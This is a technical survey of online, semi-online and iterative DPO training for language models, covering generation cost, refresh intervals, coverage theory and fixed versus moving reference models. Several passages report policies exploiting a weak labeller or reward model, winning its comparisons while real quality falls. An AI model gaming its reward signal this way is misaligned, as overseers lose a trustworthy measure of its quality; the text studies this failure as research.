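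In another check, on the helpfulness task, asking the labeller to favour shorter answers when quality was similar cut the average response from about 120 tokens to 90. The human quality score fell from 4.08 to 3.72, still above the 3.44 that offline DPO received in the main evaluation. A stronger instruction to prefer short answers cut the average to about 40 tokens and the score to 3.26, barely above the starting model's 3.19. The moderately short version kept a little less than half of the lead over offline DPO, so the raters clearly valued length or the extra content that comes with it.

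In He and colleagues' version, online DPO's responses averaged 654 characters on helpfulness, compared with 275 for offline DPO. On harmlessness, they shrank from 115 characters to 45. Whether online DPO makes responses longer or shorter evidently depends on what the labeller rewards in each task.

Weak labellers can do more serious damage. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran online DPO with labellers ranging from DeBERTa, a small older language model, to GPT-5. Policies trained with DeBERTa often won more than 90% of the comparisons with the starting model that DeBERTa judged, while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points, a kind of failure that can't be detected from the labeller's own win rate.

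### The cost of every step

Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 training steps to visibly change the policy's behaviour. At 128 pairs per step, that is 256,000 pairs, so the policy has to generate 512,000 responses and PaLM 2-L has to process each pair twice. Guo and colleagues point out that no individual user could supply that many preferences, which rules out this approach for tailoring a model to one person.

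A particular difficulty with online DPO is that its stages have to wait for each other. The policy can't generate the next batch until it has been updated, and the update can't start until the labeller has judged the current batch. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* avoids these frequent calls to a labeller by generating a batch from the policy before training and mixing it with existing data. The amount of text generated in online DPO isn't unusual. Dong and colleagues' iterative recipe generated 960,000 responses over three rounds, although it kept at most 60,000 pairs.

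Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, reduce the waiting by generating new responses while the policy trains on earlier ones. The responses are therefore slightly out of date by the time the policy trains on them. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) combines this approach with a different loss designed for off-policy data, and reports better speed and performance than online DPO.

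Other researchers try to generate fewer responses. *OPTune* (2024) generates new responses only for the prompts whose current responses have the lowest rewards, and reuses the existing responses for the other prompts. This cut generation time by 30% to 50% and made training 1.27 to 1.56 times faster, with results close to those of full regeneration. If the 30% cut produced the 1.27-fold speed-up and the 50% cut produced the 1.56-fold one, generation must have taken about 70% of the total time.

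Selecting pairs carefully for labelling is less promising. Oh and colleagues had the policy generate several candidates per prompt, then compared random pairs with pairs chosen by an active-learning rule. The rule selected the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain and the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. It brought no consistent gain in win rate, even with GPT-5 models as labellers, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random pairs, though it prevented some collapses in the weakest model, Gemma-2B. Since the rule chooses among existing responses, it can't reduce the number the policy has to generate.

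In 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues moved the selection to before generation in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*. Their method, DOTA, sorts the prompts into clusters and tries a few from each. It then generates more pairs from clusters where the policy gives the losing response a higher probability than the winning one, but still occasionally samples neglected clusters. It scores each pair by log π(y_l | x) − log π(y_w | x), which needs no reference model.

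This measure is based on the idea that a pair the policy ranks badly should produce a large update. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the derivation treats it as a guarantee, even though the gap between two log-probabilities doesn't determine how much the parameters change. The measure also tends to be higher when the winner is the longer response, because every extra token lowers a response's probability, so it could steer training towards pairs that reward length.

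The savings are nevertheless substantial. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B, with computation in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations):

| Pairs used for training | Computation | Average on benchmarks with fixed answers | Average on open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 19.80 | 42.43 | 61.95 |
| Random 30% of prompts | 5.82 | 39.25 | 57.21 |
| Generate for all, then select 30% | 10.80 | 42.74 | 61.77 |
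| DOTA: select 30%, then generate | 5.97 | 42.79 | 61.88 |

DOTA matched full training with less than a third of the computation, and it used barely more than random selection. In the third row, training on 70% fewer pairs saved 9.0 exaFLOPs, so training on all of them must take roughly 12.9, which leaves about 6.9 for generation and scoring. That is about a third of the total computation, whereas in OPTune these steps took 70% of the time. The set-ups differ, but generation can be expected to take a larger share of time than of computation, because a model writes one token after another and often leaves much of the hardware's arithmetic capacity idle.

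Zhang and colleagues train the policy in three rounds, with a new reference model after each, although they call this online training. The savings they measured are therefore for iterative DPO. In a loop that generates at every step, choosing better prompts would have to help by reducing the number of steps, an effect they didn't measure.

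## How often new responses must be generated

Guo and colleagues generated new responses from the policy at every training step, while Dong and colleagues did so only about once every 310 steps. Both approaches beat offline DPO, but the experiments used different models, prompts and labellers, so we can't tell from comparing them how often new responses are needed. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this more directly by varying the synchronisation interval s, the number of updates between refreshes of the generator, while keeping the starting model and the labeller the same.

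### Mathematics and chat at different refresh rates

The starting model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. For mathematics, the team used about 260,000 problems with known answers, 64 per update, and a program that checked each final answer. A preference pair consisted of a random correct solution and a random incorrect one. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each model solved:

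| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO (s = ∞) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO (s = 100) | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO (s = 10) | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO (s = 1) | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

NuminaMath gives the most precise comparison, with 1,980 test problems and standard errors of about half a point. Refreshing the generator every 1, 10 or 100 steps gave scores within 0.3 points of each other, while offline DPO scored about 3 points lower. On Math500, the longest interval scored slightly higher than the others. The standard errors reflect only the variation among solutions sampled from a trained model, so a second training run could easily reverse the small differences between intervals.

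Offline DPO achieved more than half of online DPO's gain on Math500 (6.3 of 11.3 points). Part of the remaining gap may come from a difference in reference models rather than from the lack of fresh responses. The offline run kept its reference model fixed, while the other DPO runs updated theirs along with the generator because online training with a fixed reference model risked collapsing into very short answers.

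The chat experiment avoids this problem by using a fixed reference model throughout. Its prompts were 1,000 real user questions to ChatGPT, and the labeller was a reward model, Athene-RM-8B, whose highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses formed each pair. Training lasted 1,500 updates, with 32 prompts in each. Two versions of GPT-4 then judged the results:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
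|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO (s = 10) | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO (s = 5) | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

The semi-online runs again finished much closer to online DPO than to offline DPO. The exception is Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, where the model trained with a refresh every 10 steps scored 7.4 points below online DPO. That gap is well outside the confidence intervals of about 2 points on each score. With the older judge, the same model was almost level with online DPO, so the gap could be specific to GPT-4o as a judge.

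The large gap to offline DPO may partly come from a difference in the number of labels. The 1,500 updates amount to 48 passes over the 1,000 prompts. If the offline run reused its original responses on every pass, it learned from 1,000 distinct pairs, while the online run learned from up to 48,000. The team picked each run's best checkpoint using rewards on separate prompts, which limits the damage from overfitting but doesn't make up for having fewer labels. The mathematics runs had far more prompts and therefore repeated them much less, which may be why offline DPO fell less far behind there.

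These semi-online runs also refreshed the generator far more often than a typical iterative recipe does. At s = 10, the chat run had 150 refreshes. At s = 100, a single pass over the mathematics problems would include about 40. The results show that a policy can learn well from responses up to 100 updates old, but they don't show that three large rounds are as good as online DPO.

### Why an interval of 100 failed on chat prompts

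The chat table has no row for s = 100 because Lanchantin and colleagues found training at that interval too unstable. They point out that 32 updates made a full pass over the 1,000 chat prompts. At s = 100, the policy would therefore go through the same prompts about three times before the generator changed. In the mathematics runs, 100 updates covered only 6,400 problems, about 2.5% of the set, so every update in that interval used new problems.

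The training settings probably made the repetition more dangerous. A pair keeps a substantial weight in the DPO update until the preferred response's implicit reward leads by about 3. That lead requires the two responses' log-ratios to differ by 30 nats at the β of 0.1 used for mathematics, and by 300 nats at the β of 0.01 used for chat. Chat training can therefore push the same two log-ratios ten times as far apart before the pair's weight becomes small.

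The optimiser may have contributed too. Adam, a standard training algorithm, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so even tiny, noisy gradients can produce updates of normal size. A constant called epsilon, added to the denominator, limits this effect. The team found that a larger epsilon made sudden collapses less common, and used 10⁻⁴ for mathematics but 10⁻⁸ for chat. They didn't test whether a larger epsilon or a larger prompt set would make s = 100 workable for chat.

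An interval of 100 updates can be harmless in one experiment but seriously harm training in another. Before choosing an interval, it helps to at least check how many times the policy will train on each prompt before new responses are generated.

### What less frequent generation saves

Semi-online training needs as much generated text as online training, but it can generate the text in parallel with the updates. Suppose generating and labelling a batch takes one minute, an update also takes one minute, and each job has its own GPUs. In online DPO, the two jobs must alternate, so ten updates take 20 minutes.

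With s = 10, the generator doesn't need the new weights yet, so it can produce the second batch while the trainer uses the first, and the same ten updates take 11 minutes. With s = 100, 100 updates take 101 minutes instead of 200. In this example, an interval of 10 saves 45% of the time, close to the maximum of 50%.

Longer intervals also let many machines work on thousands of prompts at once. Lanchantin and colleagues expect this to matter most for large models, where generation takes a lot of compute, and for agents that take a long time to finish each task. They used 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generation. They note that the speed-up depends on the software, but didn't report how much time the semi-online runs saved.

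Old responses cause more trouble for many reinforcement learning methods than for DPO. These methods often correct for a response's age with an importance weight, which is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Small changes in token probability multiply over a long response, so if each of 500 tokens has become 1% more likely, the weight is about 145.

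Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that a few such responses can dominate an update. They measured the problem with the effective sample size, which estimates how many equally weighted responses would be as informative as the actual batch. If one response in a batch of 64 has 64 times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size is only about 4. Their method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and subtracts a baseline chosen to reduce noise. It kept training stable with responses up to 128 steps old. The DPO loss avoids this problem because it uses no importance weights.

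*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method equalled or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming, while making better use of each sample. Generating new responses at every step therefore doesn't seem essential for reinforcement learning either, provided that the method can handle older responses.

### Fresh responses can still become repetitive

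Generating new responses frequently doesn't guarantee that they will vary. Lanchantin and colleagues tracked the entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities, which measures how evenly probability is spread across the possible next tokens. With only two possible tokens, the entropy is 0.69 nats if they are equally likely and 0.06 nats if one has a probability of 99%.

In the mathematics runs, entropy fell substantially under online DPO, semi-online DPO and GRPO, even though average solution length remained stable. Entropy appeared to stay high under offline DPO, but the team measured it on the training responses, which for offline DPO came from the original model. Offline training may have reduced the policy's entropy just as much without this showing in the measurements.

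Lower entropy makes usable pairs rarer and less informative. Tu and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to address a similar lack of variety. Lanchantin's team added a reward for entropy to the loss, at several strengths, but couldn't reliably keep entropy stable. Entropy fell less in chat training, perhaps because a reward model gives more gradual feedback than a check for the right answer.

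The team also tried pairing every correct solution in each set with every incorrect one. This made little difference compared with using a single random pair, which suggests that adding pairs from the same responses helps less than adding different responses.

### Three rounds against generation at every step

In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a comparison closer to ordinary iterative training. They trained two versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each in three rounds. One version generated all its responses at the start of each round, and the other generated them at every step. For both versions, they replaced the reference model after each round.

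The loss wasn't plain DPO. Instead of simply telling the policy which response won, it asks the policy to match the labeller's reward gap. A large NVIDIA reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, supplied the rewards for both training and evaluation. The average rewards were:

| Round | Chat prompts, generated once per round | Chat prompts, generated every step | AlpacaEval prompts, generated once per round | AlpacaEval prompts, generated every step |
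|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.753 | 5.916 | 5.894 | 5.992 |
| 2 | 5.875 | 5.986 | 5.980 | 6.060 |
| 3 | 5.981 | 6.056 | 6.051 | 6.157 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that step-by-step generation is generally better than generating once per round, but that its lead shrinks with more rounds. The win rates against the starting model on the chat prompts support this. After one round, step-by-step generation had a win rate of 85.7% and generating once per round had 75.9%. After three rounds, the rates were 90.1% and 90.3%. However, win rates have little room to rise above 90%. Between the first and third rounds, the reward gap on the same prompts shrank from 0.163 to 0.075 but didn't disappear, and on the AlpacaEval prompts, which came from a different source, it grew slightly. Generating once per round was about one round behind on both sets.

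The two versions also used different amounts of data. The team stopped online training after at most 250 updates because it required so much computation. At 64 prompts per update, that is at most 16,000 prompts, compared with 100,000 to 120,000 in each round of the other version. Online training achieved higher rewards from far fewer prompts, although each prompt took longer to process. The team ran each 70-billion-parameter version only once, so the smaller gaps could also be noise.

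Plain DPO also improved with repeated rounds. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with responses generated once per round won 68.0% of comparisons with the starting model after one round, 76.1% after two and 83.0% after three. No matching run used plain online DPO.

Online training lost its advantage when the labeller was worse. In another test, Sun and colleagues replaced the NVIDIA reward model with one trained on the offline preference pairs. The online policy's win rate after one round fell from 85.7% to 52.9%, far below the 81.7% that offline DPO achieved with the original labels. During training, the new reward model's scores kept rising while the NVIDIA model's scores fell, which is clear evidence that the policy was exploiting its labeller. Generating fewer batches might have limited this exploitation. Sun and colleagues recommend online training only when a strong reward model or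 a reliable way of checking answers is available.

### Coverage

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why even a few refreshes can help so much. The explanation is based on coverage, or how well the generator's responses represent those the ideal policy would give.

They study a simplified kind of policy. Each response has a fixed list of d numerical features, φ(x, y), and the policy has d adjustable weights, θ:

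π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(θ · φ(x, y))

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must still be scaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If all the weights are zero, the policy equals the reference model. The formula has the same form as the one for DPO's ideal policy, with θ · φ in place of r/β, so learning the ideal policy means finding its weights, θ⋆.

The learner can learn about a feature from a pair only if the two responses differ in it. Kim and colleagues therefore define coverage by comparing how much the features vary under the ideal policy and under the generator. The coverage number C is the smallest number for which the ideal policy's variance is at most C times the generator's in every direction of feature space, so a higher C means worse coverage.

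For example, suppose a prompt has only two responses, A and B, and the ideal policy gives each half the time, so two of its responses differ 50% of the time. If a generator gives A only 1% of the time, two of its responses differ 1.98% of the time. Its coverage number is 50/1.98, or about 25, so it must generate roughly 25 times as many pairs to produce as many useful comparisons.

### Why offline learning is slow

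The paper proves a limit that applies to every method that learns only from the reference model's pairs. Let R be the greatest distance allowed between the ideal weights and the reference model's weights, and C(R) the worst coverage number at that distance. For some ideal policies, the average error in the learned weights after n pairs is at least of the order

√(d × C(R) / n)

Halving the error takes four times as many pairs, which is normal in statistics, but poor coverage multiplies the number of pairs needed at every level of accuracy. The proof uses hard cases in which the ideal policy spreads its probability fairly evenly, while the reference model almost never gives some of the responses. In these cases, the coverage number grows exponentially with R.

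An on-policy learner escapes this because its first batch moves the policy closer to the ideal one. The improved policy has better coverage, so its responses make the next batch more informative. If the current weights are within a distance r of the ideal ones, the new distance after another round satisfies

r_new² = ξ × C(r)

with high probability. Here ξ is a constant that is roughly inversely proportional to the number of pairs per round. The formula assumes that each round uses only new pairs and trains on them until the DPO loss is as low as possible, with the original reference model.

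The coverage number at distance r is never more than e^(2r). With this cautious value, a starting distance of 3 and ξ = 0.01, the new distance is 0.1 × e^r:

| Rounds completed | Distance from ideal weights, at most | Coverage number, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 403 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 56 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 1.3 |

Most of the improvement comes in the first three rounds. After that, the generator's coverage is almost as good as the ideal policy's, and the remaining error is noise from the limited number of labels. The KL divergence from the learned policy to the ideal one is at most the square of the distance, so its upper bound falls from 9 nats to about 0.013. With β = 0.1, the policy would then be at most 0.0013 below the maximum of the regularised objective J.

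By the same formula, five batches from the reference model guarantee only a distance of 0.90, and guaranteeing 0.11 would take about 315 batches. A particular offline run might do better than the guarantee, but the lower limit shows that no method can avoid the harm from poor coverage in every case.

The batches must be large enough, however. If each round used less than about 45% as many pairs, the example's first calculation would give a distance above 3, and the formula would no longer guarantee any improvement. Above this kind of threshold, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. If every round at least halves the distance, getting from 3 to below 0.1 takes at most five rounds, and getting below 0.001 takes at most twelve.

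The batches themselves still have to grow for high accuracy. For a target error ε, and ignoring less important factors, Kim and colleagues compare the total numbers of pairs as follows:

- offline: at least C(R) / ε²
- on-policy: the larger of R² / ε² and C(R) × log(R / ε)

On-policy training doesn't remove the 1/ε² that comes from noisy labels. It stops poor coverage from multiplying it.

### How large each round should be

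The theory also suggests that rounds shouldn't all be the same size. The number of pairs needed to shrink the distance by a given proportion depends on C(r)/r². With C(r) = e^(2r), this quantity is 45 at a distance of 3, 14 at 2, 7 at 1, 11 at 0.5 and 122 at 0.1. The first round has to be large because the generator's coverage is poor, and the last because precise learning requires many labels, but the rounds in between can be smaller.

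Under a slightly stronger assumption about how quickly coverage improves, Kim and colleagues prove that such a schedule removes the extra logarithmic factor from the total. The number of rounds then depends on the starting distance but not on the target accuracy. They didn't try this on language models. Dong and colleagues used three equal rounds of 20,000 prompts, and a natural test would be to repeat their setup with fewer prompts in the middle round and more in the others.

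### What the proof assumes

The proof requires that the trained policy can reach the ideal policy with weights no further than R from the reference model's. It also requires fixed features, whereas a neural network's internal features change as it learns. The ideal policy's responses must also vary in every direction, since otherwise comparisons could not reveal the effect of some weights.

The convergence result also assumes that the labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model, and so sometimes prefers the response with the lower reward. In many experiments, including Lanchantin's, the labeller always picks the higher-scoring response. No finite weights minimise the DPO loss in that case, so the convergence result doesn't apply to these experiments.

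The constants are also far too large to be useful for planning an experiment. With ten features, β = 0.1, R = 3 and the best plausible value for the variation in the ideal policy's responses, the formula requires nearly 5 billion pairs per round to guarantee the result in the example above with 95% confidence. Real training runs use tens of thousands of pairs. The proof identifies a mechanism that could make repeated generation efficient, but it can't be used to predict how many rounds or pairs a language model needs.

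### Testing the theory on language models

Kim and colleagues ran two experiments in which offline and iterative DPO used the same starting model and the same labeller. On the TL;DR summarisation task, they trained a small Pythia model for five rounds, generating two new responses to every prompt in each round. The offline version trained for five passes on the first round's pairs. Across five repetitions of the experiment, the iterative version kept improving, while the offline version levelled off early and got worse after its first pass.

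For general chat, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds, or three offline passes, with β = 0.05. A public reward model, ArmoRM, labelled the pairs. AlpacaEval 2 win rates were:

| Training | Adjusted for length | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.97% | 31.37% |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.26% | 41.18% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 39.83% | 37.64% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 43.16% | 40.99% |
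| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 45.44% | 43.54% |

After one round, iterative DPO was still behind offline DPO, which had made three passes over its data. New responses then raised iterative DPO's adjusted win rate by another 5.6 points. Its advantage didn't extend to science questions or truthfulness, where offline DPO scored higher (65.61% against 64.51% and 57.16% against 55.54%), and the two were almost equal on general knowledge.

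These experiments help to rule out a better labeller as the full explanation for iterative DPO's advantage, though it may explain some of the differences in other studies. Zhang and colleagues attributed part of the advantage to iterative DPO's separate reward model, and found that replacing that model with the policy's implicit reward made their own method worse. But in Kim's experiments, a separate reward model labelled the offline pairs too, and a gap remained. Lanchantin's offline runs also used the same labeller as the online ones.

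The number of labels is harder to rule out as an explanation for iterative DPO's advantage. Three rounds of new responses gave it three times as many distinct pairs as the offline version, and in the summarisation experiment it had five times as many. No offline run drew the same number of distinct pairs from the starting model. If coverage matters as much as the theory implies, the extra pairs should improve such a run only modestly. If they close most of the gap, iterative DPO benefits mainly from not reusing its data.

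The researchers also tried a version of the loss that uses the probability of each preference, calculated from the reward model's scores, instead of just a winner and a loser. In theory, this removes the labels' randomness and makes the error shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, down to a limit set by the reward model's own errors. In practice, this version reached an adjusted win rate of 43.99% after three rounds, compared with 36.45% offline. Generating new responses therefore helped here too, but the more detailed labels didn't beat ordinary DPO.

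### Does coverage explain why a few rounds are enough?

The theory plausibly explains why frequent refreshes bring diminishing returns. DPO needs responses that vary in the same ways as the ideal policy's, but they don't have to come from the latest policy. Once the generator's coverage number is close to 1, a newer generator can't make the pairs much more informative. In the numerical example, this happens after three rounds.

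The proof doesn't explain online DPO itself, because it assumes that the trainer minimises the loss completely on each new batch. Doing that with the 64 pairs in one of Lanchantin's batches would mostly fit noise. Online DPO takes one small step per batch and relies on many batches to average the noise out. Since the proof doesn't model that process, it shows only that a few large rounds can work well, not that they should match generation at every step.

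Lanchantin's results still fit the idea informally. At the low learning rate used in the mathematics runs, 100 updates on new problems may change the policy too little to affect coverage much. On the chat task, several passes over the same prompts could change it much more. The relevant measure would then be how far the policy moves between refreshes, which depends on the learning rate, β and repetition as well as on s. A simple test would be to measure the KL divergence between the generator and the policy just before each refresh. If the explanation is right, training should start to degrade at a similar divergence on both tasks, even if reaching it takes 100 updates on one and several thousand on the other.

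## Keeping or updating the reference model

A loop that refreshes the generator can either keep the starting model as the reference throughout (a fixed reference) or repeatedly replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy (a moving reference). Dong and colleagues kept the starting model for all three rounds, while Sun and colleagues switched to the latest policy after each round.

Whether the reference model is kept fixed or updated affects which policy the loop moves towards. A fixed reference keeps the regularised objective J the same in every round. If the reference is updated each round, the loss penalises distance from the previous round's policy. After the first round, the loss then no longer refers to the starting model, and "KL from the reference" no longer measures distance from it.

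### How the rounds compound

Suppose that the labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model and that every round reaches its ideal policy exactly. Let π₀ be the starting model and π_k the policy after round k. With a moving reference, the formula for the ideal policy gives:

π₁ ∝ π₀ × exp(r / β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ × exp(r / β) ∝ π₀ × exp(2r / β)

Each round multiplies in the same factor again, so after K rounds:

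π_K(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(K × r(x, y) / β)

If the reference model is updated to the latest policy after each round, K exact rounds produce the same policy as a single exact round with β divided by K. For example, three rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one round at about 0.033. With a fixed reference, every round has the same ideal policy, so exact later rounds would change nothing. In practice, later rounds can still help because the first round stops well short of that ideal.

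In the earlier example with two responses, where A and B have rewards of 1 and 0 and β is 1, a moving reference leads to these policies:

| Rounds | Probability of A / B | Average reward | KL from starting model | KL from previous policy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | – | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.731 / 0.269 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.881 / 0.119 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
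| 3 | 0.953 / 0.047 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.45 |

From the first policy to the third, the reward rises from 0.73 to 0.95, while J, measured from the starting model, falls from 0.62 to 0.45. Whether this fall is harmful depends on the β you wanted. With β = 1/3, J would instead rise from 0.69 to 0.79.

In the example, the reward keeps rising after the first round even though nothing remains to be learned about A and B. This makes some earlier results harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues also saw rewards rise from round to round while updating the reference model, and some of that rise could have happened even if fresh responses were no better than old ones.

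### BPO: using the generator as the reference

In *BPO*, Xu and colleagues argue that the reference should be whichever model generated the current responses. The labels describe that model's responses, so they want the policy to stay near it, where the feedback is relevant. They trained Gemma-2b, a small Google model, on three tasks with β = 0.1. A reward model built on DeBERTa labelled the pairs, and it also judged the results by comparing the policy's responses with reference texts. The table gives the average win rates over three runs:

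| Training | TL;DR | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.8% | 66.2% | 51.2% |
| Offline DPO | 72.0% | 82.2% | 77.5% |
| Online DPO, fixed reference | 77.2% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Online DPO, moving reference (BPO) | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.7% |

All the trained models used the same labeller and the same number of labels, about 10,000 per task, a control that many experiments on fresh responses lack. With a fixed reference model, switching to online training gained 5 to 19 points, which can't be explained by extra labels or a better labeller.

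Updating the reference model added another 12.3 points on TL;DR but only 2.9 on helpfulness. The 0.8-point difference on harmlessness is within the variation between runs.

Xu and colleagues also tried a version that suits human annotators because it needs only two labelling phases. Halfway through training, the policy generated the second half of the pairs and became the new reference. This version reached 80.2% on TL;DR and 89.1% on helpfulness, well above offline DPO. They say it significantly outperformed online DPO on TL;DR, but the 3-point lead is weak evidence because the standard deviation across three runs is 2.3. They included no two-phase run with a fixed reference, so the gain over offline DPO could come from the fresh responses, the new reference or both.

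### Why BPO may work for a different reason

When the reference moves at every update, it is identical to the policy at the moment of the update. Both implicit rewards are then zero, the loss is log 2 for every pair, and its gradient is

−(β / 2) × (∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x))

This gradient doesn't pull the policy towards any model. β only scales the step, and the learning rate and number of updates determine how far the policy moves. A KL penalty can't keep the policy near the generator here, because the penalty's gradient is zero when the two are identical.

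IPO and SLiC, the other two losses in the experiment, give the same gradient apart from a constant factor. An optimiser such as Adam largely cancels such constants, so the three versions of BPO should behave almost identically. Their TL;DR win rates were close, at 89.5%, 88.6% and 90.1%, while the fixed-reference versions ranged from 77.2% to 83.7%.

A likelier explanation for BPO's advantage is that updating the reference lets the policy move further toward the labeller's preferences. With a fixed reference, DPO gives less weight to a pair once the policy's implicit reward favours the winner, whereas updating the reference at every step keeps each pair's weight at 0.5. Moving further may not make the policy better overall. Oh and colleagues found that a policy can win most of a DeBERTa labeller's comparisons while getting worse on general benchmarks. BPO's win rates can't rule out the same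 problem, because its labeller was also its judge.

One further test fits neither explanation well. Xu and colleagues gave online DPO a much better fixed reference, a model they had already trained with BPO. By the exact formula, this should have made the ideal policy better. The weaker policy also starts out behind this reference on most pairs, which should give those pairs more weight. But the run still did worse than BPO. Training on 10,000 pairs probably doesn't bring a policy close to the formula's solution.

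BPO was also unstable in its simplest form, with a single LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model). Performance deteriorated early in training. Training five adapters and merging them afterwards fixed this, and all the methods in the table used five. Replacing the reference with a moving average of the policy did not help. The averages either failed within about 40 updates or moved so slowly that they behaved like a fixed reference.

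### Mathematics with a Python interpreter

In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) keep the reference model fixed when they want to maximise reward with a KL penalty, and update it after each round when they want to maximise reward alone. They expected updating to work better on the kind of problem used in training, and a fixed reference to preserve more of the model's other abilities.

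Their models solve problems over up to six turns, writing Python code and reading its output. The DPO loss skips the interpreter's output, since the policy didn't write it. In each of three rounds, the policy attempted about 20,000 problems 30 times each, and every usable problem supplied one random correct solution and one random incorrect one. The table shows accuracy for Gemma-1.1-7B:

| Reference | β | GSM8K | MATH |
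|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| Fixed | 0.1 | 79.9% | 48.0% |
| Moving | 0.01 | 81.7% | 50.1% |
| Moving | 0.1 | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| Moving | 0.5 | 82.8% | 49.7% |

At β = 0.1, the moving reference scored 4.0 and 3.2 points higher. Xiong, Shi and colleagues attribute this to the change of objective. They argue that a KL penalty matters less in mathematics, where correctness is a reliable reward and correct solutions are a small part of the possible answers.

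The numbers don't fit that explanation very well. By the compounding formula, three rounds with a moving reference at β = 0.5 are equivalent to a fixed reference at β = 0.167, which is a stronger penalty than the fixed run's 0.1. The fixed run should therefore have scored higher, but it scored lower on both tests.

Both runs at β = 0.1 use the starting model as the reference in the first round, so they should be identical until that round ends. By then, the moving run had already reached 81.5% and 49.1%, higher than the fixed run's final scores. Perhaps the later rounds harmed the fixed run, or perhaps repeated runs differ by a point or more. The formula is also only a rough guide here, because a correctness check always prefers the correct solution, and the DPO loss then has no finite optimum. A fixed run at β = 0.033 would have been the natural control, but the only fixed run used 0.1.

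The smallest β, which let the policy change fastest, gave the largest improvement in the first round but diminishing gains afterwards. Xiong, Shi and colleagues attribute this to the policy's outputs becoming less varied, which left less to learn from in the next batch.

They partly remedied this by having the previous round's policy write 10 of the 30 solutions in every run in the table, while the current policy wrote the other 20. When the current policy wrote all 30, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 83.1% on GSM8K and from 51.2% to 49.5% on MATH, where the third round brought no improvement. The GSM8K difference is only about 11 questions, but the MATH difference is about 85 out of 5,000. Slightly old responses can therefore be useful when they add variety, even though they are less on-policy.

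Training also did little to extend what the model could solve. With more than 16 attempts per problem, the starting model and the trained models solved about the same share of problems. We would expect this from the compounding formula, because it only reweights responses that the starting model can already produce.

### When a fixed reference was the unstable choice

In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, keeping the reference model fixed sometimes caused online DPO to collapse into very short answers. Accuracy on validation problems fell when this happened, and faster training made the collapse more likely.

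They suspect that the cause was the distribution of answer lengths, which had one peak at very short answers and another at very long ones. Early in training, the shorter answers were more often correct, so the pairs trained the policy to give shorter answers, and in an unstable run the answers became much too short. When the reference model was updated along with the generator, answers gradually became longer instead.

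This is surprising because a fixed reference is supposed to be the cautious option. The weights on the pairs may partly explain it. As the policy moves away from a fixed reference, its log-ratios grow. They are sums over tokens, so long answers can produce large and erratic ones. The weights then vary widely from pair to pair, whereas a reference that moves at every step weights all pairs equally. Lanchantin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

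Their chat runs, which had a fixed reference and a weaker penalty, did not collapse in this way, but the answers grew longer because the reward model scored longer answers higher. The risk of collapse evidently depends on the task and the labeller as well as the reference.

The moving reference also complicates their comparison of refresh rates in mathematics. At s = 1, the reference was always identical to the policy, while at s = 100 it could be up to 100 updates old. Changing s therefore changed the penalty as well as the age of the responses. The scores were still similar, so either both changes had little effect or their effects cancelled out.

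### The case for a fixed reference

Kim and colleagues object to the moving reference because, as K grows, the compounding formula moves all the probability onto the highest-reward response. They want the policy to match the ideal policy for the chosen β, and by that standard a higher reward can be a worse result. In the example, the labeller prefers A to B 73.1% of the time, but after three rounds the policy's implicit rewards, measured from the starting model, imply 95.3%.

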